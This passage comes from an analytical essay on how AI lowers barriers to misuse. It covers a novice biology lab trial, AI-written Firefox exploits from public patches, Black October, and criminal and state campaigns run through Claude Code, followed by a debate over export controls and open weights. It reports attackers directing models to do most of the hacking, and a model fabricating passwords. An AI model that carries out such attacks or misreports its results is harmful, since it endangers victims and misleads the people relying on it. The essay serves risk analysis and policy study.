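The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily explain a difference that small.

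The other results were slightly better for AI. The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in keeping human cells alive and growing: 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also split the work into 22 smaller steps, and on 21 of them a larger share of the AI group completed the step.

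A statistical analysis done after the trial, which combined all the tasks, suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly reduced the success rate or more than doubled it.

Participants with and without AI both named YouTube as their most useful source, ahead of any single model. Over the eight weeks, those with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that they were missing out. Those who used the models most were no better at growing cells than those who used them least.

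The trial is much better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but the tasks turned out to be far harder than expected. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate steps into one project, tasks that would make a real attempt more likely to fail. But a terrorist group could take longer than eight weeks or recruit somebody with training. Hong and colleagues point out that experts can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions. A group with one trained biologist might therefore gain more from AI than a group of beginners,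 which the trial did not test.

### Why later models may help more

Researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, studied the participants' questions and the models' answers. They found that the models often gave wrong advice, even on planning that needed no laboratory work (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, November 2026).

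For one task in the original trial, 56 people in the AI group were counted as having chosen the right materials. According to their notebooks, only 29 of them then used a plan that could have worked. Twelve completed the task, so the success rate for the hands-on part was 21 per cent measured against the 56, but 41 per cent measured against the 29. Manual skill was therefore probably a smaller obstacle than it first appeared. The 41 per cent may be too high for beginners in general, because those who planned correctly may also have been better in the laboratory.

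Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. The older models also gave poor answers to badly written questions, which beginners tend to ask. Finding out how much difference the improvement makes in the lab would require a new trial.

The benefit was already large for work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave beginners biology problems to solve, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (range 2.6 to 6.9). Models working alone often did better than beginners working with them, so many beginners were not using the models as well as they could have. This study and the laboratory trial used different tasks and can't be compared directly, but the contrast suggests that models help people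 much more with planning than with carrying out the plan.

Several of SecureBio's scientists think people take too much comfort from this. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest kinds of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. One result from the trial supports them. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult without a teacher, yet more than half of the participants without AI taught themselves to do it.

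There is also evidence that AI is still weak in the laboratory. In *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), Gamow Labs gave five AI agents the records of 20 real research projects and asked them what the laboratory should do next. The best two agents met about 41 per cent of the marking criteria. When given a one-sentence hint, the agents often showed that they had the knowledge but had not applied it. The marking was strict, because it rewarded agents for matching the laboratory's actual decision, even though another choice might sometimes have been just as sensible. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* cites a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it with experiments.

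AI has probably made biological attacks by beginners somewhat more likely, but nobody has measured by how much for current models. Open-weight models could add to the danger because they refuse fewer requests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with. For now, controlling access to materials looks like a better defence than relying on attackers' lack of skill.

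### A browser attack for $1,000

Hacking requires no laboratory, so models can do much more of the work. Epoch AI tested how much GLM-5.3 could do, using the Firefox browser, which has about 200 million users. Firefox's makers publish security fixes in its source code before the update reaches users. During this delay, which security researchers call the patch gap, a fix can reveal the flaw it repairs.

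*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 exploited the gap in all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. A user who merely visited the test page would have lost a file from their computer. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. None of the companies hosting the model blocked the work.

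The $1,000 covers only the final attack on each version. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on all the Firefox research, including early tests and building a realistic environment to practise in. That is ten times the budget of a lone professional on RAND's scale of attackers, and a tenth of a leading criminal group's. But once somebody has a working set-up, even the lone professional could pay for about ten attacks.

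A similar sum spent on Google's Chrome browser produced no successful attack. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Firefox's maker, Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. The fix should make similar attacks harder, at least until someone finds another flaw to use instead.

An attacker would also have to get victims to visit the page, avoid detection and use the stolen files. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* lists similar remaining steps for attacks on flaws already made public. It adds that writing the exploit used to be the step most limited by scarce expertise, and that frontier models have largely removed this limit. In one of its experiments, Claude Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox fixes.

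This makes the fourth view weaker for cyber crime than for biology. A criminal gang that lives by fraud already knows how to lure victims and turn stolen passwords into money. It usually lacked the skill to write exploits, which the model supplies. A gang that wanted to black out a city would also have to understand the power company's control systems and get through defences that a browser attack does not face.

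The best response to the Firefox test is still the kind Kapoor and Narayanan favour. Ament and colleagues advise software makers to keep fixes private until release, and to release them faster. Firefox and Chrome now issue weekly updates. That may be too slow when an attack takes less than two days to build, but a software maker can shorten the delay without waiting for governments to agree on who may have a model.

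### Would an open Mythos have been "fine"?

The release of GLM-5.3's weights in August was a rough test of warnings made in April about Claude Mythos Preview. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said it "would be an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted chaos if attackers could use it.

About a month after the weights came out, Nathan Lambert noted that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold and that little seemed to have changed. He also argued that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought there would have been more attacks, but that they would have continued the existing trend at a faster pace.

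Then, in late October, one serious flaw after another became public during a week that the software industry named Black October. On 30 October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by his claim but was "nervous about it". He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for a costly period in which the whole industry would have to change how it works with software. He also gave more credit to people who had predicted instability without predicting catastrophe.

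Nothing known about the causes of Black October points to GLM-5.3. The most disruptive case was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. According to *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026), two security companies that were trying to help found the flaws independently, using closed models from OpenAI and Google. An audit had already found one of the flaws in 2024, but the PHP Foundation had not fixed it, partly because nobody could work out how to exploit it.

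Human mistakes then made things worse. News of the flaws leaked before the fix was ready, and the foundation blamed one company for showing a video of the attack and another for publishing fixes six hours early. Attackers were already exploiting the flaws when the official fix came out. Thousands of sites were affected, including British government and Japanese banking systems, and many operators shut down their servers.

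Some of the other cases had even less to do with advanced AI. Le Fil IA's *[AINews] Octobre noir* (2026), an AI-written summary of a technology newsletter, mentions a flaw that had been in the programming platform GitLab since 2014. It also describes an Indian company that issued digital security certificates with very weak secret keys, including the number 4. A researcher reported that Claude broke the keys in a single request. Silcock notes that people still disagree about how much AI has changed computer security, and that AI companies have an interest in making the change look dramatic.

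Keeping GLM-5.3 private would therefore not have prevented PHP2Shell. This supports Lambert's case only a little, because the quiet month after GLM-5.3's release is weak evidence of what would have happened in April. By the end of August, selected defenders had been using Mythos for months to find flaws in important software. If criminals had obtained Mythos in April, they could have searched for those flaws at the same time as the defenders.

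A month or two is also a short time to judge by, since hackers can stay inside a network for months before anybody notices. Fasano and colleagues think GLM-5.3 significantly increases the hacking ability available to criminals, though they acknowledge that it helps defenders too. According to Axios, Z.ai reported in August that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Barry found that open models trail closed ones by six to seven months at hacking, so defenders with access to the best closed models should usually be able to search for flaws first.

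So far, the prediction of disaster seems exaggerated for GLM-5.3, though "fine" seems too mild a description of the autumn of 2026. "Disaster" and "fine" are both too vague to settle the argument. A better prediction would name a kind of damage, such as a hospital system staying offline for a week, and a date by which it should have happened.

### What the attackers supplied themselves

Two of Anthropic's 2025 reports allow a comparison between a lone criminal and a state, since both used Claude within a few months of each other. The August report described a criminal who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including emergency services and health-care providers. The ransom demands sometimes exceeded $500,000. The same report described a man with apparently little skill who sold ransomware, software that locks up a victim's files,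 for $400 to $1,200 a copy.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people stepped in for only a handful of decisions in each campaign. The group broke into a small number of its targets. Claude also made things up, such as passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its results.

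| Attacker | What Claude did | What the attacker supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Lone extortionist | Helped break in, sorted the stolen files, worked out how much to demand | The decision to attack, a way to collect payment, the risk of arrest |
| Ransomware seller | Most of the difficult programming | A product idea and customers |
| Chinese state-sponsored group | Most of the hands-on hacking | A list of valuable targets, a purpose-built system for running Claude, staff to check the results, a government that wanted the secrets |

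The extortionist attacked nearly as many organisations as the state group. AI let one person do work that would previously have taken a team. But the extortionist could choose any victim with weak defences and money to pay, whereas the state group wanted particular secrets from organisations that were often well protected. A spy agency can also use stolen information for years, while a criminal usually has to sell it or threaten to publish it.

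The same pattern holds for physical violence. Boko Haram, which reportedly used mostly closed models to plan attacks, already had fighters and weapons. A lone admirer of the group could have planned an attack with the same models but would have had nobody to carry it out.

In 2026, hackers began to rely more on tools that anyone can download. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reported. The attack shows that free tools can play a part in an operation against a government, but Axios did not name a culprit, so the attack isn't evidence that a small group could run one.

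According to Le Fil IA, Microsoft blamed Storm-0940, a hacking group aligned with China, for breaking into the software company ConnectWise in a campaign that became public in October. The group used ARTEX, a free AI tool designed for testing network security, against the Microsoft 365 systems of more than 2,250 organisations, making about 2,900 login attempts a minute. In some cases it gained privileged access in under three hours. Criminal gangs can download ARTEX too, so the tool gives a state little advantage over them, and any other advantage must come from the state's people, targets and patience.

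These cases probably give a distorted picture of who misuses AI. Anthropic was able to catch the extortionist and the Chinese group and close their accounts because they were using its service. A criminal who runs GLM-5.3 on a rented server leaves no trail with the developer. As more criminals switch to open models, public reports of AI-assisted crime could become rarer only because nobody is in a position to see it.

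None of these small groups killed large numbers of people or shut down a country's power supply. But many modest attacks could also do a country great harm. If a thousand criminals each did what the extortionist did in 2025, they would hit 17,000 organisations, and the clinics and town councils among them would have no security team like Mozilla's to protect them.

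## Where claims of inevitable spread mix the classes

Public claims about AI proliferation seldom distinguish a lone extortionist from a spy agency. Restating six claims from 2025 and 2026 as an actor, a capability, a route and a date shows how much the speakers leave out.

Anthropic predicted in April 2026 that abilities like those of Claude Mythos Preview would soon "proliferate". The same announcement mentions attacks by China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, attacks on individual hospitals and schools, and the need for America and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI. Two days later, the podcast host Wiblin said in *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026) that it would be "an actual disaster" if the model reached "criminals or hostile state cyber actors". *Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025) calls a model like DeepSeek's "the perfect assistant" for a nonstate actor who wants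 a weapon of mass destruction.

The other three claims are about selling or withholding American technology. *You Can't Export-Control the Future*, published by the International Center for Law and Economics on Truth on the Market, describes AI as "less like uranium and more like malware". Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) write in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* that three years of chip controls "did not open a durable Chinese gap; in fact, the gap narrowed". Helen Toner told 80,000 Hours in a September 2025 interview that American companies that want to sell chips abroad say "if the US doesn't sell it, then China will sell it".

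| Claim | Actor | Capability | Route | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not named | Finding and exploiting software flaws as Mythos does | Not given | Soon |
| Wiblin | Criminals and hostile states | Mythos itself | Not given | None, because it is a warning and not a forecast |
| Pan and Cheng | Nonstate groups | Help with weapons of mass destruction | Downloading a model | Already, in April 2025 |
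| Truth on the Market | "Adversaries" | AI in general | Several | None |
| Graylin and Rosenwasser | Chinese companies | Models at or near the frontier | Their own training | Already, in July 2026 |
| Chip sellers, as Toner told 80,000 Hours | Foreign governments, with China as the supplier | Computing power for very large data centres | Buying chips | As soon as an American deal fails |

A claim with all four parts can still be wrong. The chip sellers' argument is among the most specific in the table and has some of the weakest evidence. But specific claims are much easier to check. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), for example, covers only terrorism and ends with nine predictions that later events could prove false.

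### From one Chinese company to anyone

Pan and Cheng conclude from the low cost of training DeepSeek's model that frontier models are no longer only for billion-dollar companies, and then turn to terrorists. For cheap training to support that step, they would need to show that a terrorist group could do what DeepSeek did. It would be evidence of this if a group with $1 million trained a model as good as a recent Chinese one. Nobody has reported such a case, and the largest stage of Kimi K3's training would have cost about thirty times as much.

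Their better argument is that DeepSeek published its weights. A group can run a downloaded model where no developer can watch it or refuse its requests, however much the training cost. Their proposed remedy also fits this argument. They would tax AI developers according to how much each product could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so that developers would add safeguards or keep the most dangerous models private. The tax could protect people from terrorists only if terrorists get their models from developers, because a group that trained its own would not pay it.

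"Perfect" was still too strong a word for 2025. In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, the leading American models of that summer did not significantly change how many completed the central tasks.

The editor's note above Graylin and Rosenwasser's essay also broadens their claim. According to the note, they argue that America "cannot stop the spread of frontier AI through export controls", but their evidence is mostly about Chinese companies. Some of their examples involve other actors. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and Singapore's national model also builds on Qwen. These cases show that a city or a small state can adapt a large company's published model, but they are poor evidence that either could train a frontier model.

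### From small groups to great powers

The comparison with malware suits criminals, who need only a copy of a file. But Truth on the Market applies it to chip controls, arguing that what matters is "less whether adversaries can ever obtain compute" than whether companies can secure and monitor the systems they run. This is reasonable if the adversary is a gang, which needs few chips, but China's main shortage is computing power. Truth on the Market therefore assumes that a control too weak to stop a gang is also useless against a great power.

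Stout (2026) makes the centre's case at greater length in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, pointing out that American export rules generally don't cover freely published software and that a court might strike down a ban on downloading it. These are good reasons to doubt that a government could ban open models, but they don't apply to chips.

On chips, Stout cites economists who studied a 2007 American rule on exports to China. They found that imports of the controlled goods fell in the short term, but the affected Chinese firms and their suppliers then spent more on research and filed more patents in the same technologies. Chip controls may similarly push China to build its own industry sooner.

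If Chinese factories caught up, the controls would become useless whether or not criminals were downloading old models. Stout writes that the gap in chips is narrowing, but David Feith, in testimony published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that China's best chips are falling further behind. Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's output favour Feith's view for now.

Stout concedes that export controls can "buy time" but recommends abandoning them. That could be right if the controls buy little time and have serious drawbacks. Stout describes the drawbacks, including the risk that companies around the world will adopt Chinese chips and software, but does not estimate how much time the controls have bought.

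Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but counts DeepSeek's success against them. That success is reasonable evidence against the controls if they were meant to prevent any good Chinese model, but much weaker evidence if they were meant to limit how many experiments China can run or how many copies of a model it can use.

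Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite the market share of Chinese open-weight models. On OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many models, these went from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. Programmers may choose them because they are cheap, so the figure is better evidence of demand than of how close China is to the frontier.

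Developers who assume China will steal their models anyway may also do less to protect them from everyone else. Toner told 80,000 Hours that America was not on track to stop China from stealing its best models. She still wants developers to improve their security, because giving up might let North Korea, a terrorist group or a disaffected young person steal the models as well.

### From one maker to every buyer

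Toner disputed the chip sellers' assumption that China can supply whatever America refuses to. She said China was struggling to meet its own demand, so it could not have matched a reported deal to send hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's next chips to the United Arab Emirates.

Later figures support her. At Epoch AI's rate of about seven Huawei chips to one of Nvidia's, replacing 200,000 Nvidia chips would take roughly

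200,000 × 7 = 1.4 million

Huawei chips, or nearly everything the company is expected to make in 2026. China would have to leave its own developers with almost none.

Impressive new Chinese chips can make the supply look larger than it is. According to Toner, Huawei used a front company to get a large stock of advanced parts for its chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, after American rules had forbidden the trade. The chips worked, but they were poor evidence of what Chinese factories could produce.

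The Washington Examiner's *America won't win the AI race by ceding markets*, an opinion piece, makes the sales argument more broadly. It warns that competitors "fill the gap" when American firms leave a market. It also notes that Chinese cloud companies have committed about $84 billion to AI infrastructure through 2027, which is less than an eighth of the $725 billion that Graylin and Rosenwasser expect the world's largest cloud companies to spend in 2026 alone.

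For ordinary uses, though, the sales argument is much stronger. Toner says that foreign governments often want help fitting a model into their existing systems, which doesn't take hundreds of thousands of chips. China can offer that help. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes how Malaysia announced a national AI system in 2025 that ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei chips. The government withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure, so America still had some say over whether Malaysia used the Chinese product.

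For models, "someone will build it" leads to "everyone will have it" only if someone publishes the weights. Sharma gives commercial reasons to expect companies to keep publishing them. Alibaba uses its free Qwen models to attract customers to its cloud service, and Moonshot's income from paid access reportedly tripled after it released Kimi K3. But a company can change its strategy, and Beijing was reportedly considering controls on the weights of China's most advanced models even before it published its draft rules in October.

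Publishing a model can also favour some users over others. Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. A cloud company that breaks the licence risks a lawsuit, while a criminal running the model on a hijacked server will probably ignore the licence.

### From eventually to soon

Anthropic gave "the rate of AI progress" as its reason for expecting abilities like those of Mythos to spread soon. On one test of exploit writing, the prediction came true in under five months, but this also depended on Z.ai's decision to publish GLM-5.3.

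A forecast based only on falling training costs would have been far less urgent. Choussat expects the price of training an AI scientist to reach single-digit millions of dollars only by the end of the 2030s. Anyone who cites falling costs to predict what terrorists will have next year needs another premise, such as an expected release or theft. For hacking, the measured lags of open models can serve as that premise. For laboratory work in biology, nobody has measured how much current models help, so any predicted date is mostly guesswork.

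The word "ever" can cause the opposite problem. If a control succeeds only if it keeps adversaries from ever obtaining computing power, then every temporary control counts as a failure, even though a government might want one that holds a rival back for five years.

### Where the broad claims are right

Once a good model's weights are public, it is nearly true that "anyone can get it". Just Security says most governments, universities and start-ups will never have the resources to build frontier models from scratch, and expects them to build on open ones. Small groups can use the same weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, agrees that developers lose control when they publish weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

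A speaker may also have no need to know which actor will break through. Suppose that criminals have a 30 per cent chance of using a certain model to attack a bank this year, that a hostile state has a 40 per cent chance, and that the two are independent. The chance of at least one attack is

1 − (0.7 × 0.6) = 58 per cent.

The bank's security chief can act on that number because many of the repairs would be the same in either case. Anthropic wanted companies to fix their software, and its vague prediction was adequate for that. But a government choosing between chip controls and more police needs separate estimates of the two chances.

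Joining two actors with "or" makes a forecast easier to fulfil, because either actor will do, but it makes a warning like Wiblin's harder to defend. Saying that it would be a disaster if criminals or hostile states got Mythos implies that it would be a disaster if either group got it, which could be true of one group and false of the other.

### Reassurance about the wrong actor

Lambert argued that little seemed to have changed since GLM-5.3's release, then quoted both Anthropic and Wiblin as examples of exaggeration. The apparent lack of change is some evidence about criminals, who often have to reveal themselves to collect a ransom, but much weaker evidence about states, whose spies try to stay hidden. Lambert didn't claim that hostile states are harmless, but his conclusion that the world would have been "more or less fine" made no exception for them.

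It is easy to mix the classes in biology too. The laboratory trial tested beginners, so it provides little reassurance about what AI could do for a state weapons programme, which has trained staff and can take years. The notes to a January 2026 80,000 Hours interview about AI biology tools suggest that "mid-tier actors (not amateurs)" are getting the most dangerous boost. If so, testing beginners could miss the group whose use of AI adds the most risk.

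Even a sound argument about one kind of actor can reassure people about another. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) argues that developers behind the frontier can't use open models to start a cycle of self-improving AI, because the research takes too much computing power. This is plausible for a company with few chips. It is less convincing for a great power that could run the models on a large supply of chips, and it doesn't apply to a criminal who only wants to break into a bank. danielms works for a company that serves open-weight models, discloses this interest, and is mainly worried about AI takeover. Readers who see only the title could take it as reassurance about a much wider range of risks.

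### Why people mix the classes

Part of the confusion comes from the word "proliferation", which writers use in different senses. *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, finds that people have studied the subject too little and often reduce it to armed groups getting autonomous weapons. It adds that armed drones and language models can spread for different reasons. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, uses the word for the worldwide spread of American AI products, which it presents as a success. Truth on the Market rejects a "nonproliferation regime" and calls for "defensive open-source proliferation". No one knows how many readers these uses have misled.

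Descriptions of the capability can be just as confusing. Toner notes that Chinese uses the same word for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at roughly human level, and general-purpose AI, meaning a tool with many uses. A Chinese plan to put chatbots in factories could therefore sound in English like a plan to build human-level AI.

People also quote gaps between models without saying which actor they apply to. In the September 2025 interview, Toner recalled that in 2023 she had used an estimate that China was two to three years behind. DeepSeek then released its R1 model only three months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, and some people told her there was no gap. But early reasoning models needed little computing power, so R1 was an unusually easy case. Nine months after OpenAI previewed the next version, o3, Toner knew of no Chinese model that matched it, and she put the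 overall gap at six to 12 months.

All these figures compare Chinese companies with American ones. The three-month figure was also relevant to small groups, because DeepSeek published R1's weights. If DeepSeek had kept them private, anyone who quoted "three months" in a debate about terrorists would have been citing a figure about a company with thousands of chips.

Disagreement about the purpose of export controls adds to the confusion. According to Toner, American officials first justified the chip controls by pointing to China's armed forces and human rights abuses, although drones and surveillance cameras rarely need the largest chips. Officials later pointed instead to China's ability to build very advanced AI. By 2025, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, was describing victory over China as a larger share of the chip market. Selling China more chips is a success by Sacks's standard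 but a failure if the aim is to keep China from building very advanced AI.

Some of the people making these arguments also have money at stake. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter supporting open-weight AI. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI soon joined them, though both sell mostly closed models, and that Anthropic did not. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) quotes the letter's statement that "relying solely on closed models is not inherently safe". Nvidia sells the chips that run open models. Restrictions on those models would hurt competitors of Anthropic, which sells closed ones.

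The idea that each company's interests dictate its view of proliferation is an inference, and OpenAI fits it poorly. Days before OpenAI signed the letter, Stout criticised Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, for calling open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they discourage investment in better ones. An argument may also be right even if the company making it stands to benefit.

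Some of the motives are not commercial. Toner suspects that many people who campaign against proliferation talk about hackers and terrorists because their fear of AI taking over sounds less respectable. Since terrorists would be just as dangerous in ten years, these campaigners seem to be asking for permanent controls, even if they want only a short delay.
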